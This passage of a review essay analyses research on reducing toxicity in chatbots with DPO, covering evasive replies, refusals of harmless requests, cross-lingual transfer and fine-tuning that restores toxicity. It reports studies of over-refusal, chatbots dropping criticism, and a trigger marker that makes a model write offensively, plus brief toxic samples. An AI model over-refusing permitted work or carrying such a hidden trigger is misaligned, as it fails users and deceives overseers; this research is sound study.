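| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5% | 58.2% | 63.2% |

All four chatbots scored highest after training on self-written pairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that such pairs preserve ability best because they add no outside information that might interfere with what the chatbot already knows. This is plausible, and the 5-point gap for Qwen2.5 supports it, but the two middle chatbots also improved with human-written pairs. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 45.6% when its self-written pairs came from 3,000 prompts instead of 20,000, a lower score than with human-written pairs.

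The scores are also surprisingly low. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report about 61% for Llama 3 8B and 71% for Qwen2.5 7B after their own safety training, although they started from base versions. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the four answer letters, so a model couldn't lose marks by answering in the wrong format. If Zhang and colleagues' chatbots lost marks that way, some of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better knowledge.

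After training on self-written pairs, Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K fell from 86% to 85%, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 85% to 86%. These results suggest that training did no noticeable damage, but they are weaker evidence that it made the chatbots smarter.

### Relevance to the user's message

Relevance declined more. The similarity scores in the previous section fell for all three base models, but they measure relevance only roughly, because a sensible reply can also score low if it uses different words.

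The sample replies that Klein and Nabi print are more revealing. In one prompt, somebody suspects a Mexican colleague of dealing drugs and planning to steal from work. The trained Mistral replied that it wasn't sure whether he was a drug dealer or was going to steal things. In another, a parent tells a daughter not to judge all Mexicans, but adds that you can say they are all short. The untrained model replied that it hated Mexicans. The trained one replied that it had "heard people say" that they weren't sure if they could call someone short.

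Klein and Nabi point out that their trained model began to question the assumptions in its prompts. The first reply does so weakly, and the second is close to meaningless. When they used the model as a rewriter instead, it turned the suspicion about the colleague into a long paragraph of advice on professionalism and talking to the personnel department.

The researchers also had an uncensored version of Qwen2.5 7B pick the best continuation from several models, based on both toxicity and whether the text made sense. It picked the trained Mistral's most often, 9 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, which the paper calls simply Llama 2 7B. If that means the untrained version, most of whose continuations were toxic, then toxicity can't have had much effect on Qwen's choices.

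A model can get a low toxicity score even when its replies are poor. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) uses the term pseudo-detoxification for a model whose output always passes as safe but is repetitive and uninformative. The paper studies knowledge editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters. Fine-tuning had the same effect on Mistral, which wrote gibberish after it was trained only on toxic text.

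### One complaint, three replies

Suppose a user writes, "Your damn app charged me twice and nobody answers the phone. What am I supposed to do?" The message is angry but reasonable. The table gives three possible replies with invented scores from 0 to 1. A classifier scores toxicity and a person scores relevance.

| Reply | Toxicity | Relevance | (1 − toxicity) × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Try reading your bill properly, you idiot." | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
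| "I'm sorry you feel that way. Let's keep things respectful." | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Ask for a refund in writing. If they refuse, dispute the charge with your bank." | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The second and third replies are equally good by the toxic ratio. The product in the last column distinguishes them, just as J shows when a rewriter is polite but loses the meaning.

Developers could pair the insult with either of the other replies. Both pairs would teach the chatbot not to call people idiots, but the first pair would also teach it to brush them off. A user with a real problem may find being brushed off nearly as annoying as the insult. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which safety refusals made users less satisfied when the chatbot's attitude didn't suit the situation.

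### Variety

Dist-1, a common measure of variety, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Dist-2 and dist-3 are the same measure for sequences of two and three words. Klein and Nabi report all three.

| Model | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, untrained | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
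| Mistral 7B Instruct, trained | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

The paper's claim that training left diversity largely unaffected is true of the base model but not of the instruction-following model, which is closer to what people use as a chatbot. The instruction-following model's dist-1 score halved, and its other two diversity scores fell by 24% and 11%.

Longer replies may explain part of the drop. Klein and Nabi note that detoxification generally made the output longer, and common words such as "the" recur more often in a longer text, which lowers dist-1 in particular. They don't report scores for replies of equal length, which would show whether length contributed to the drop.

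Preference training often reduces variety even when the data isn't about toxicity. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compared several methods with plain imitation by measuring how much a model's replies differed in meaning. Every preference method except ORPO made the replies more alike. The paper suggests ORPO may be an exception because its loss includes an imitation term. Adding such a term to DPO might therefore help with variety as well as with the falling probability of neutral replies.

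### Canned replies in older chatbots

Evasiveness was already a problem around 2020, when chatbots often had a separate safety classifier that replaced a risky reply with a fixed one. Xu and colleagues tried this, and they also trained chatbots to give the fixed reply without a classifier. One version of the fixed reply began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for sharing, and the other was the stock change of subject described earlier.

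Crowd workers then read pairs of conversations and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to at length. They preferred the original, untrained chatbot to the apologetic one by 60% to 40%. They preferred it to the one that changed the subject by only 54% to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that an unexpected topic at least gives people something to talk about.

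An automatic score did not reflect the difference. It measured how many words a reply shared with a human reply in ordinary small talk, and it was 0.189 for the apologetic chatbot and 0.182 for the original. The apologetic chatbot apologised in only 1.2% of those replies, so the apologies could have little effect on its score.

Xu and colleagues controlled how often the chatbot apologised by changing the proportion of apologies in its training. When they raised the weight on these examples from 0.1 to 1.0, the share of its replies to Reddit messages that a classifier flagged as offensive fell from 4.5% to 0.4%, but the share that were apologies rose from 17% to 83%.

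People also disliked a chatbot that avoided sensitive topics. They preferred the original, by 63% to 37%, to a version that used a classifier to change the subject whenever politics, religion, drugs, medical advice or sex came up. But a version with both this classifier and a safety classifier tied with the original. The researchers couldn't explain the tie, so the first result may overstate how much people dislike these changes of subject.

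Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which people enjoyed a chatbot's apologetic, sympathetic replies to abuse more than avoidance or a counter-attack. They also cite a study in which avoiding the subject while addressing the user by name was the best way to prevent further abuse. The best reply may therefore depend on whether the user is a frustrated customer or a persistent harasser.

### Adversarial DPO

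Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, tried to make a chatbot less toxic without making it evasive. They began with Llama 2 7B, which wrote two ordinary replies to each prompt. A larger Llama 2 model labelled one as preferred and the other as rejected. Plain DPO would train on only these two replies.

Adversarial DPO adds a third, toxic reply. To produce it, Kim and Lee first trained the model on 8,000 conversations from Xu and colleagues' provocation experiments in which a chatbot had said something offensive. They put a special marker in each conversation. Afterwards the model wrote offensively when the prompt contained the marker and normally otherwise.

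With y⁺ for the preferred reply, y⁻ for the ordinary rejected one and yᵗ for the toxic one, the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))] + γ × [ln(π(y⁺)/π_tox(y⁺)) − ln(π(yᵗ)/π_tox(yᵗ))])

The β term is ordinary DPO. The γ term applies the same method to the preferred and toxic replies, but its reference, π_tox, is a frozen copy of the model with the marker in the prompt. Training therefore also moves the chatbot away from its own offensive version. Kim and Lee set β to 0.3 and γ to 0.2.

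GPT-4 judged the trained chatbots' replies in ordinary conversations and in hostile ones, where people had tried to provoke a chatbot. "Marked" means that the first stage of training, by imitation, included the offensive conversations.

| Training | Coherent, hostile | Evasive, hostile | Toxic, hostile | Coherent, ordinary | Evasive, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 86.0% | 35.1% | 4.7% | 91.3% | 9.4% |
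| Imitation, then DPO | 91.5% | 56.0% | 0.1% | 81.5% | 23.7% |
| Marked imitation | 73.8% | 31.7% | 13.3% | 98.5% | 2.2% |
| Marked imitation, then DPO | 89.8% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 87.7% | 10.9% |
| Marked imitation, then adversarial DPO | 92.6% | 33.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 2.7% |

Plain DPO nearly eliminated toxic replies, but more than half of the chatbot's replies to hostile users were evasive. Plain DPO also made the chatbot more evasive and less coherent in ordinary conversation, where there was hardly any toxicity to remove. Adversarial DPO avoided nearly all of these side effects. Its toxicity rate was higher than plain DPO's, but still only 1.2%, or about nine replies out of 772.

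In one sample prompt, a user who had lost his job over a single mistake asked for help burning down his boss's house. The DPO chatbot asked him to hold on because it needed to understand the question. The adversarial DPO chatbot told him not to resort to violence, said it was sorry about the job, and asked whether he could talk to a friend or relative.

The last two rows of the table are the fairest comparison, because both chatbots started from the same model. Kim and Lee trained each chatbot only once, and GPT-4's judgments agreed only moderately with people's. Still, the difference in how often the two chatbots gave evasive replies in ordinary conversation is large, at 10.9% against 2.7%.

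Kim and Lee think DPO drifts towards "I don't know" because the preferred and rejected replies are often hard to tell apart, so a vague reply is a safe compromise. Their measurements also fit another explanation. DPO can make the preferred replies less likely, as Razin and colleagues found, and some of the lost probability may have gone to evasive replies. On Kim and Lee's measure, where zero means the preferred replies are as likely as before, DPO scored −2.0 and adversarial DPO scored 0.06.

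The model became evasive when it was trained with plain DPO on two ordinary replies. Adding a clearly toxic reply made it less evasive, which is encouraging for toxic-neutral pairs.

### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot may refuse far too often if the safe half of its training data consists of refusals. The evidence comes mostly from training on dangerous requests, such as how to commit a crime, rather than on insults. This evidence is relevant here because the model that writes the sentence pairs can also write a refusal as the "neutral" reply to an offensive message.

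Lu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. The two larger models then responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts. But they also refused many harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. On one set of such prompts, Qwen2.5 7B answered 34% and Llama 3 8B answered 59%.

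Their explanation is that training a model to refuse one prompt, x, also makes it more likely to refuse a similar prompt, x′:

change in p(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how strongly training on x affects the model's output for x′. It was high between harmful prompts and prompts that only sound harmful, and it hardly changed during training, so refusals spread from the first kind to the second. In the early and middle stages of training, the smallest model's probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10%.

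Models refuse more harmless prompts when the training data contains no harmless examples. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), such training raised the refusal rate on plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 5.1% to between 44% and 55% for one with 3 billion.

Machine-written pairs can reduce refusals of harmless requests if the generator rewrites harmful prompts as harmless ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harm from each dangerous request and keep the rest. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet legally. They then trained an uncensored Llama 3 8B to refuse the harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

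| Harmless training examples | Refused ordinary requests (Koala) | Refused maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5% | 0% |
| About 22,000 general ones | 57% | 96% |
| 248 matched ones | 21% | 1% |

A small number of closely matched examples worked much better than a large general collection. From the general examples, the model had apparently learned to refuse almost anything phrased like a request. The paper's text says the matched examples brought refusals below their original level, but its table shows that refusals rose above that level on all five sets of harmless prompts.

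As a different remedy, Lu, Xu and colleagues first trained the model to represent harmful prompts differently from those that only sound harmful, and then did the safety training. This raised the share of harmful-sounding prompts that Qwen2.5 7B answered from 34% to 71%, and its safety score fell by only one point. But when GPT-4o mini compared ordinary replies from the versions with and without this first step, it chose the version with it only 46% of the time.

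### Polite replies that say little

Safety training can also make a chatbot's answers less useful, a loss that counting refusals would miss. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without safety training on prompts that both answered. The reasons GPT-4.1 gave for preferring one reply to the other most often concerned how practical and complete the reply was, ahead of its presentation or accuracy.

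The generator's instructions may cause some of the blandness. Zhang and colleagues told their chatbots to rewrite toxic text with a focus on "growth and potential rather than criticism". One of their examples turns the claim that an idea is dumb and won't work into the suggestion that it "might need some refinement to be more effective". The rewrite removes the warning that the idea won't work along with the insult.

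DPO on thousands of these toxic and neutral pairs rewards the chatbot for dropping its objections along with its insults. The paper tests toxicity, perplexity and exam knowledge, which couldn't reveal whether the chatbot had stopped objecting. A better prompt would tell the generator to keep the criticism in the neutral sentence. It would also be better to test whether the trained chatbot still tells users when they are wrong.

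## Does the effect carry over to other languages, veiled insults and later training?

Training on English pairs can make a model less toxic in many other languages, though it helps least in languages the model handles less well. It is much less clear whether the training reduces hostility expressed without swear words, partly because the classifiers that score replies often miss such hostility. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless text, can bring back some of the toxicity.

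### English pairs tested in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train six models on the 24,576 English pairs that Lee and colleagues had made with GPT-2. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Korean. The prompts came from RTP-LX, a multilingual counterpart to RealToxicityPrompts. Its makers had some prompts translated from English and wrote others to draw out insults specific to one culture.

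The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25, averaged over the languages. A separate multilingual model measured the perplexity of the continuations.

| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
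| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

Toxicity fell sharply in every model, even in Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were trained mostly on English text. The larger models improved less, but this may be due more to the training method than to their size. The researchers adjusted every parameter of the two smallest models, but for the others they trained only a set of added parameters amounting to less than 2% of the total.

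The samples suggest how the models avoided being toxic. One Spanish prompt contains a death threat against gay people. Before training, mGPT followed it with an insult. After training, it closed the quotation marks and continued as if the threat were a quote in a news report. That is a sensible way to continue a document, but it wouldn't work as a chatbot's reply to a user who made the threat.

### Why training in English affects other languages

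Li and colleagues searched mGPT for neurons like the toxic ones that Lee and colleagues had found in GPT-2. Of its 196,608 neurons, 36 both pointed towards toxicity and responded to toxic English prompts. Some of these neurons promoted related words in several languages, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. They also responded to toxic prompts in many other languages, and DPO weakened those responses.

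Suppressing all 36 neurons directly reduced mGPT's average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The neurons can therefore influence toxicity in every language tested, but this doesn't prove that DPO works mainly through them. Yang and colleagues found that the most toxic neurons explained only a minor part of DPO's effect in other models.

The effect was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pre-training data. To see whether mGPT represented these languages differently from English, the researchers used only the model's internal states to match 200 toxic prompts in each language with their English translations. Toxicity fell more in languages where the matching was more accurate. The correlation was 0.73, so matching accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in toxicity reduction between languages (0.73² = 0.53).

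Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the experiment with four instruction-following models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. DPO on the same English pairs reduced toxicity in English and in other languages. Similarity between sentence representations predicted the effect only for Gemma 2 9B. The amount of web text available in a language was a better predictor, with moderate correlations for Gemma and Llama 3.1 but not for the two Aya models.

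Results for the same language can also differ between models. Dutch was among the languages in which mGPT improved most, but Dutch results improved little in the later experiment.

### Polite replies in the wrong language

The English training had side effects in other languages. Llama 3.1 more often answered in a language other than the prompt's. In one sample, a toxic German continuation became harmless but was no longer in German. The Aya models kept to the prompt's language but became less fluent. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend training in each language separately, especially for languages in which the model has seen little text.

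They also cite an earlier comparison of synthetic and human-written preference data in English, in which models trained on the synthetic data were less toxic in English but more toxic in other languages. That data covered general preferences rather than toxicity, so the result may not apply to toxic-neutral pairs, but it is a reason to test machine-written pairs in more than one language.

Training a model to imitate the neutral texts reduces toxicity less reliably across languages than DPO does. When Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their models on only the neutral halves of the same pairs, toxicity rose.

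In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) had mixed results with a similar method. They fine-tuned Aya Expanse 8B on 300 neutral sentences in one language, taken from a multilingual version of ParaDetox. The model then completed toxic sentences in seven languages. Its average toxicity without this training was 23.1 out of 100.

| Training language | Change in average toxicity |
|---|---|
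| Spanish | −10.4 |
| German | −9.3 |
| Arabic | −2.3 |
| Russian | −0.5 |
| English | +2.0 |
| Chinese | +8.2 |
| Hindi | +9.6 |

In Beniwal and colleagues' table, training in English or Hindi made the model more toxic, while training in Arabic made it slightly less so. These results don't support their conclusion that training in Indo-European languages works better, because English and Hindi are Indo-European and Arabic isn't. The paper's text reports an improvement of 2.34 points for English, but in the table that figure is for Arabic. With so few sentences, the particular examples may have mattered as much as the language.

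### Insults that English data doesn't cover

Dan and colleagues surveyed a wider range of research and concluded that safety training transfers unreliably between languages, partly because people disagree about what is offensive. A model trained on English pairs may miss an insult specific to another culture, or avoid a word that the group it once insulted now uses with pride. They also warned that detoxification may push a model towards generic, formal or English-sounding text in languages with little training data.

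The experiments above can't show how serious these problems are. Li and colleagues didn't analyse how much culture-specific toxicity fell, and they tested only languages that Perspective API supports. These are mostly languages with plenty of text online, so the averages leave out the languages where the training is likely to work worst. The survey also identifies mixed languages such as Hinglish as a weak point, since there is little data for training or testing on them.

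### What a single swear word can teach

Many ParaDetox pairs differ by one or two words. DPO trains the model on the difference between the two texts, so such a pair mainly teaches it which words to avoid.

Take "so why would anyone believe this moron?" and its neutral version, which ends in "person". The first six words are the same, so their probabilities are the same in both sentences and cancel out when DPO subtracts one log-probability from the other. Ignoring the question mark, this leaves:

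margin = β × [change in ln p("person") − change in ln p("moron")]

Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the probability of "person" from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers that of "moron" from 0.1 to 0.01. The log-probabilities change by +0.51 and −2.30, so the margin is 0.28 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.56. The model can reduce the loss this way without learning anything about contempt. It might still write "People like him shouldn't be allowed to vote", which contains no insulting word but is at least as hostile.

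Such a pair may teach something broader, because a model represents related insults in similar ways. But veiled insults pose a more basic problem. Their hostility lies in their meaning, so a rewrite that keeps the meaning is still hostile, as in the rewritten story about the narrator who feels uneasy around black customers. A same-prompt pair avoids this problem because the neutral reply can reject the hostile idea instead of rephrasing it.

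Pairs that chatbots write for themselves fall between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.93 between the two halves of ParaDetox pairs and 0.79 for self-written pairs based on ToxiGen. The chatbots usually rewrote whole sentences, so the training signal didn't depend on a single word.

### Do the models avoid veiled hate?

Zhang and colleagues' chatbots became less toxic on ToxiGen's veiled prompts after training on ParaDetox, which contains everyday swearing, though the size of the effect varied widely. The chatbots' own veiled insults may not have become rarer, because Perspective API, which was used to measure toxicity, often misses them.

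The same researchers used 10,000 tweets from the Implicit Hate collection to test whether training on self-written pairs helped Llama 3.2 3B recognise veiled hate. The model classified 84.0% of the tweets correctly after training, up from 75.7% before. The researchers conclude that it became more sensitive to toxic content.

The AUC score from the same test casts doubt on this. AUC measures how well a classifier separates two groups, and it rose only from 0.689 to 0.709. In the paper's earlier recognition test, AUC equals the average of the success rates on toxic and harmless texts. If the researchers calculated it the same way for the tweets, accuracy could rise so much more than AUC only if the model improved on the more common kind of tweet and got worse on the rarer kind. The trained model may therefore miss more hateful tweets or raise more false alarms, but it's unclear which, because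 the paper doesn't give the proportions of hateful and harmless tweets.

A model that recognises hate can still write it. Before any of this training, Llama 3.1 8B was very good at recognising toxic ToxiGen statements but often continued them offensively.

The results in *Detoxification for LLM* are more encouraging about unfamiliar targets. Training on rewritten hate speech worked almost as well on prompts about disability, which the training data didn't cover, as on the subjects it did cover. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by between about half and three quarters for disability, and by between two thirds and four fifths for the covered subjects.

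The researchers say they tested new categories of target, not a strict change in the source of the text. Detoxify helped select the training data and also scored the results, so people would have to read the replies to find out how much veiled hate remains.

### Harmless training can bring toxicity back

Developers often fine-tune a finished chatbot again, for example to improve its answers in a particular field. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested how this affects the toxicity of a model's output. They fine-tuned six small models, which Google, Meta and Microsoft had already trained to follow instructions, on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The models then continued 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen for severe toxicity, and a hate speech classifier scored the results.

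| Model | Pre-trained only | Developer's instruction-following version | After fine-tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning on Dolly undid nearly all of the developers' reduction in toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and made Gemma 2B more toxic than its pre-trained version. Only Llama 2 7B was unaffected, and it had already been the most toxic of the instruction-following versions. Dolly isn't meant to contain toxic text, so a developer could make a model more toxic this way without noticing.

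Hawkins and colleagues also tested popular models that other people had fine-tuned and shared online, and found the changes in toxicity hard to predict. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to be uncensored was toxic 10% of the time, but a similar version of Gemma 2 was toxic only 0.8% of the time.

These models had been through their developers' general safety training, not DPO on toxic-neutral pairs. But DPO could be fragile in the same way, since Lee and colleagues found that it barely changes a model's parameters. Later training could undo its effect just by disturbing the small changes that steer the model away from insults, without having to teach it any.

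*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar problem in larger models, where harmless fine-tuning made chatbots with up to 32 billion parameters give more harmful answers to dangerous requests. The increase was smaller when the researchers had first removed the parameters most responsible for such answers, although this helped least in the largest model.

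### How easily can DPO be undone?

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with DPO on Lee and colleagues' pairs. They argue that methods such as DPO, which change the probabilities of a model's outputs, leave toxic features in its internal states. A simple classifier can still detect these features, and further training can make the model use them again.

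In GPT-2 Medium and Gemma 2B, a little further training on toxic text brought back some, but less than half, of the toxicity that DPO had removed. The abstract calls such methods "easily undone", which is a stronger claim than these DPO results support.

The DPO version of GPT-2 Medium barely changed after more training on the neutral halves of the original pairs, which DPO had taught it to prefer. The paper also gives figures for Gemma, but they are identical for toxic and neutral text, which may be a copying error. Dolly's instructions did more damage, perhaps because they were unlike the data behind the developers' safety training, or at least not chosen to match it.

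In Sepahvand and colleagues' experiments, imitating neutral text lowered the toxicity of GPT-2 Small from 0.282 to 0.237. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments, imitating the neutral halves of the same pairs made instruction-following models more toxic. The models' earlier training may also explain this difference, since the instruction-following models had safety training to lose and GPT-2 did not.

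### Making toxic and neutral text look the same inside the model

Sepahvand and colleagues propose REPO, a method that uses the same pairs to change a model's internal states as well as its outputs. It adds a discriminator, a small classifier that predicts from those states whether text is toxic or neutral.

1. The model reads a prompt with its neutral continuation, and the same prompt with its toxic one.
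2. At each token, the discriminator reads the state in the model's last layer and estimates the probability that it came from the toxic text.
3. Training adjusts the discriminator to guess better. It adjusts the language model in the opposite direction, so that the discriminator guesses worse.
4. Meanwhile, a second loss penalises the language model if its predictions on the neutral text differ from those of a frozen copy of the original model.

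The language model's loss combines the two aims:

loss = α × (change in predictions on neutral text) − (1 − α) × (discriminator's loss)

Because of the minus sign, the language model's combined loss falls when the discriminator does badly. Suppose α is 0.5 and the change on neutral text is 0.05. If the discriminator gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.105 and the combined loss is −0.03. If it can only guess, with a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.693 and the combined loss falls to −0.32.

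The model calculates its next word from its last-layer state. If that state is the same after the start of an insult as after the start of a neutral reply, the model has no basis for continuing the insult. Without the second loss, the model could make all its states alike by writing nonsense, much as Mistral did when Klein and Nabi trained it only against toxic text.

On the toxic half of the pairs dataset, REPO lowered GPT-2 Small's toxicity score to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia hardly changed (28.2 against 28.0), but toxic continuations became much less likely, and their perplexity rose from 18.1 to 70.8. REPO's effect also lasted better than DPO's when the researchers trained GPT-2 Medium and Gemma 2B further on toxic text.

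REPO's lead was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, which wasn't part of the training data. REPO scored 0.206 against DPO's 0.224 for GPT-2 Medium, and 0.215 against 0.244 for Gemma 2B. The models are also very small. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters and Gemma has 2 billion. None of the three had been trained to follow instructions. The researchers chose them because small models are easier to analyse in detail. They expect the method to scale up but haven't shown that it works on a chatbot.

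A chatbot may also need some of what REPO removes. It has to recognise abuse to answer an abusive user sensibly, and Zhang and colleagues' self-correction method depends entirely on that ability. Sepahvand and colleagues found that Gemma's exam knowledge didn't suffer, but they didn't check whether it could still tell an insult from a neutral remark. Their approach also conflicts with the result of the 4chan experiment, in which a more distinct internal representation of toxic text seemed to make toxicity easier to suppress.
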